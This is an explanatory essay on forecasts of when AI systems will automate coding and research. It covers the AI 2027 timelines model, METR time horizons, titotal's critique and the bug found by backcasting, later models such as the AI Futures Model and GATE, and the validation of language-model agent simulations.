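In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario model of how AI might develop month by month. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the calculations behind it. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe, government or company slows AI development.

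### From task lengths to a date

METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and recorded which ones AI systems could complete. A system's 80% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes 80% of the time. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

Lifland and Jurkovic extended this trend into the future. They assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, and each chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would reach that threshold after ten doublings (15 minutes × 2¹⁰ = 256 hours), which take 45 months and end in December 2028. Lifland chose ten years of work, which the horizon would reach after just over 16 doublings, in about April 2031.

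The dates come forward if the doublings speed up. Lifland gave a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 29 months,

so the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold in August 2027 and Lifland's in about April 2028. The full simulation also allows for the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and for AI speeding up AI research. It draws most of its inputs at random from ranges. The median date was 2027 with either forecaster's inputs.

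The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise. METR's horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and on another coding test the doubling time was 2.5 months. If doublings stayed steady, Jurkovic's threshold would be reached in January 2031 at the 7-month rate, February 2028 at the 3.5-month rate and April 2027 at the 2.5-month rate.

The thresholds are even less certain. Lifland thought a horizon of about six months would be enough if METR measured it on real work, but he required ten years on METR's test tasks. The factor of 20 reflects his judgement of how much easier the test tasks are than real work. His 80% range for the threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years, which is almost 14 doublings, or about five years of progress at the assumed pace.

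### The stages without data

In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI systems will score about as well as the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people have also done. They then add time for everything that real work at an AI company requires beyond those tasks. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

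| What the AI system still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | METR's trend |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | Performance on METR's tasks |
| Working without tests and detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Effect of allowing only one attempt on RE-Bench |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Judgement that earlier stages mostly cover it |
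| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Judgement that extra training is quick |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Past falls in price |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | None |

Lifland and Jurkovic say that they had better data for the first stage and for cost and speed, and that they estimated the other stages "much less rigorously". No AI system had got through those other stages by April 2025, so nobody could measure how long they take. The last row allows for obstacles that nobody has thought of, as the "leak" term does in a risk model.

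The five less rigorous estimates add up to about 18 months for Lifland, 11 for Jurkovic and 48 for FutureSearch, though adding medians is only a rough guide because the ranges are wide and lopsided. FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate for the stage with the best data, yet its forecast for the superhuman coder from this method was 2032, four or five years later than the others. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which endorses and uses the method, gave a median more than eight years away. Forecasters can therefore agree on the method and the measurements and still disagree by years, mostly because of the stages they have to guess.

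### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines forecast. The forecasters published a detailed reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

#### A curve that reaches infinity

One objection concerns the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only

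4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, and would do so even if it started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model.

The forecasters reply that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI systems are rather than the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also assume a slower first doubling, which would move the curve to the right. This is a reasonable answer, but the result still depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 8%, the horizon would reach infinity after 56 months, almost a year later. The forecasters had used 10% without spending much time on alternatives, and later chose 8% as their median.

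They also defend the general shape of the growth. A time horizon compares AI systems with people, so a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The horizon can become infinite in a finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. They add that very long tasks mostly require planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another.

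Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland's intuition from his own coding is that the acceleration becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. He acknowledges that the curve speeds up too early by that standard, but he found no equally simple curve that fitted his intuitions better. titotal also showed, and the forecasters agree, that many different curves fit the past measurements and lead to very different futures.

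#### A bug that the past exposed

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it reproduced the past. This is called a backcast. The superexponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. The model also implied that, a few years earlier, AI had made AI research slower than it would have been without any AI.

The cause was mostly a programming error. Lifland estimated that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. He meant the extra speed to grow by equal proportions, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of

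1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

halfway. The program instead applied equal proportions to the whole factor and gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. It therefore assumed that AI would speed up research much sooner than Lifland intended.

In Sargent's terms, this was a failure of verification, because the program did not implement the conceptual model. A backcast, which compares the model's output with past data, revealed the error, but the forecasters had not tried one before publication. After the correction, the superexponential version fitted the past much better and the exponential version fitted it worse. The forecasters attribute the better fit to luck. They also warn against relying too heavily on backcasts, because the record consists of a few noisy measurements from three different sets of tasks.

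#### Whether the errors matter

Correcting the bug moved the median date about nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

How much this problem matters depends on what the forecast is for. The forecasters wanted to show that 2027 was a serious possibility, and a probability of 30% still supports that. Someone who needed the median to be right within a year could not have used the model. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters reply that people have to make these decisions anyway. For example, someone choosing whether to go to law school makes an assumption about when AI might do a lawyer's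 work, even if she never states it. The need to decide is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't show that this one is accurate.

### A new model and a later date

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the *AI Futures Model*, which divides the future into three stages. First, AI takes over all of a company's coding. It then develops "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers.

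The first stage still relies on METR's time horizons. No AI company has yet handed all of its coding to AI, so no one has observed what happens afterwards. The group says that only some inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

The old model's median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028, while the new model's is 2032. According to the group, most of this shift came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less came from new data. The choice of model structure evidently added several years of uncertainty to the forecast, which random sampling within the old structure could not have revealed. The new median does still lie within the wide ranges published in April 2025.

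Lifland also adjusts the new model's results by hand. He moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model and now thinks his adjusted date "looks more right" than the model's. Because no superhuman coder has arrived, this shows only that the adjustment brought the date closer to later opinions, including his own. For the last two stages, he raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

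METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model for its sensitivity to one of its 33 inputs, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing this input could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight inputs. A smaller model is easier to understand and gives its builders fewer ways to fit noise, but it may omit something important, as the gas-store model did.

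### Why a good first year proves little

The *AI 2027* forecasters have graded their own predictions for 2025. They first estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and later thought it was "more like 75%". An event forecast for two years after publication would happen after about 37 months if progress continued at 65% of the forecast pace, or 32 months at 75%.

This is a respectable result for a forecast that many people considered extreme, and it is evidence against the view that progress would stop in 2025. But the grading covers only the early part of the scenario. The following calculation uses invented models to show why that matters.

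Models A and B both start with a time horizon of 15 minutes at the beginning of 2025, and in both it doubles every four months until the end of 2026. After these six doublings, it has reached 16 hours. In model A, the horizon continues to double every four months. In model B, each further doubling takes twice as long as the one before, perhaps because developers run out of examples of long tasks to train on. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 hours takes four more doublings:

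| | Time for four more doublings | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 months | April 2028 |
| Model B | 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 120 months | December 2036 |

Models A and B make the same predictions up to the end of 2026, so measurements made by then can't help us choose between them. Someone who considered the two equally likely in 2025 should still do so, even if every measurement matches the predictions perfectly. Such a match would, however, be evidence against a third model that had predicted only two hours by then.

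METR calls measurements above 16 hours (two working days) unreliable on its present set of tasks, so they may not settle which model is right by the end of 2027, even though model A predicts a horizon of 128 hours by then and model B about 38. Jurkovic's threshold is about 16 times as long as METR's limit, and Lifland's is about 1,250 times as long. The acceleration that Lifland expects for tasks lasting weeks to months would also occur outside the range METR can measure reliably.

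Longer tasks would extend this range, but they are expensive to create. To measure a 250-hour horizon the same way, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on a single task, and enough of them would have to finish to give a usable average. Until then, forecasters could at least state in advance what they expect at the next few task lengths, so that differences between the predictions of models like A and B show up as early as possible.

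If a superhuman coder arrived later than predicted, that would not necessarily refute the original forecast either, because the forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI development down. If companies paused training for safety reasons, the forecasters could fairly say that this assumption had not held. They would then need another model to estimate how long the pause had delayed the superhuman coder.

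### GATE and the forecasts for the early 2030s

The research organisation Epoch AI released GATE, an economic model of automation by AI, in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the model starts with an estimate of the computing power needed to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do people's intellectual work. This estimate is based on a comparison with the human brain.

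The GATE model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI systems automate more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces better systems, which automate still more. A formula from growth economics converts research effort into software improvements, each requiring more effort than the last. The modellers also have to estimate how much more computing power it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Data on today's automation can inform the lower end of this range, but nobody has observed full automation.

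With its median inputs, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Several other forecasts are close to this date:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's new model | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
| METR's simpler model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| FutureSearch's overall forecast (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |

The forecasts agree less than they seem to, because they are about different events. A company could have a superhuman coder years before it had an AGI.

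The models are also related, like climate models that share code. GATE and an earlier model by Tom Davidson both take their method for estimating the required computing power from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Davidson's model inspired many choices in the *AI 2027* model. When forecasters updated Davidson's model with new data on computing power and algorithms, its forecast moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Any model that relies on the same trends would presumably have moved in the same direction, so the forecasts may agree partly because they share inputs.

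GATE and the AI Futures Project's new model provide partly independent evidence about how much computing power AGI needs. The new model uses METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain, so an error in the brain estimate would affect GATE but not the new model's first stage. The two models provide much less independent evidence about whether automated research will speed up progress as expected, because both rely on that feedback and nobody has observed it at full strength.

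### Language models as actors

Some researchers simulate the companies and governments that forecasts like these treat as background, using language models to play the people or institutions. Each model receives a description of its role and situation, chooses an action, and receives the results in the next round.

Larooij and Törnberg, in a critical review cited by Dave and colleagues, argue that language models make simulations harder to validate because nobody can see why the models decide as they do, their training gives them cultural biases, and their answers vary from run to run. By contrast, a reviewer can read the rules of a traditional simulation. A language model's decisions may also sound convincing simply because it has learned to write convincingly, which makes face validation less informative.

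The PIMMUR principles, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, address six ways in which such a simulation can go wrong:

| Principle | What the modellers should ensure |
|---|---|
| Profile | The actors have different backgrounds |
| Interaction | They influence one another through realistic channels |
| Memory | They remember earlier rounds |
| Minimal control | The instructions do not push them towards a result |
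| Unawareness | They do not know which hypothesis the modellers are testing |
| Realism | The simulation draws on observations of the real world |

Researchers can use the principles to identify a badly designed experiment. For example, if a simulated company were instructed to "avoid cheating on tests", its good behaviour would show only that it followed instructions. But most of the principles concern the set-up, so a simulation could satisfy them and still misrepresent how companies behave.

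#### Evidence under Sargent's four headings

Dave and colleagues checked their simulation of the market around AI benchmarks against these principles and Sargent's framework. When the simulated benchmark makers kept their tests secret, the gap between a system's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three. Their evidence for the simulation differs greatly between Sargent's headings. The last column is a rough judgement.

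| Heading | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Data validity | Outside sources for five inputs, including the rate of safety incidents | Some data; the modellers set many other values themselves |
| Conceptual model validation | Resemblance to known incentives; several patterns in the output | Plausibility |
| Verification | A program structure that keeps hidden information from the actors; logs of their reasoning | Inspection of the program |
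| Operational validation | Comparisons between versions of the simulation; a simpler fitted model | The simulation's own output |

Conceptual model validation is the only kind that rests on plausibility alone. Dave and colleagues based the actors' incentives on documented practice, but they did not ask funders or regulators whether they recognised themselves in the model. They list five patterns that the simulation produces, but they designed it to produce three of them and do not claim that the other two match anything in the real market.

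Data validity also rests partly on plausibility. For example, Dave and colleagues had evidence on what people in different professions use AI for, but had to judge how much each group values skills such as reasoning or safety. They also decided what each simulated benchmark rewards, which affects the main result. In the simulation, making a test secret changes what it rewards. A secret medical test gives less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning. The simulated companies are better at reasoning, so their scores rise although their customers are no more satisfied. When Dave and colleagues changed the opening set of benchmarks in one series of runs without language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction never widened on the medical and legal tests.

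In the operational validation, replacing the language models with simple rules gave the same direction of change on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on how a language model reasons. But both versions use the same scoring rules, which produced more than 90% of the effect in the rule-based runs. Their agreement therefore can't show whether the scoring rules resemble real benchmarks.

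Dave and colleagues limit their acceptable range of accuracy to the direction and order of the effects, not their size. Without real data, however, they cannot check even the directions.

#### One run is not a forecast

A single run of a simulation with language models can suggest a pattern that does not hold across repeated runs. In one of Dave and colleagues' runs, a simulated competitor released a powerful, cheap AI system, and four of the five companies with closed systems raised the share of their budgets spent on research by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three further runs, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, so Dave and colleagues draw no conclusion about how companies would respond.

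Across 50 runs, one simulated company's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when its first critical safety incident occurred. Publishing only one run as a scenario could make the company look like either a monopolist or a failure.

Part of this simulation could be tested against the real world. The cheap competitor resembles the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a powerful open model in January 2025. Dave and colleagues say that a comparison would require data on how other companies changed their research spending in the following months. The test would also need a language model trained before the release, because a newer model's training data might include how the companies reacted, and the model could simply reproduce it.
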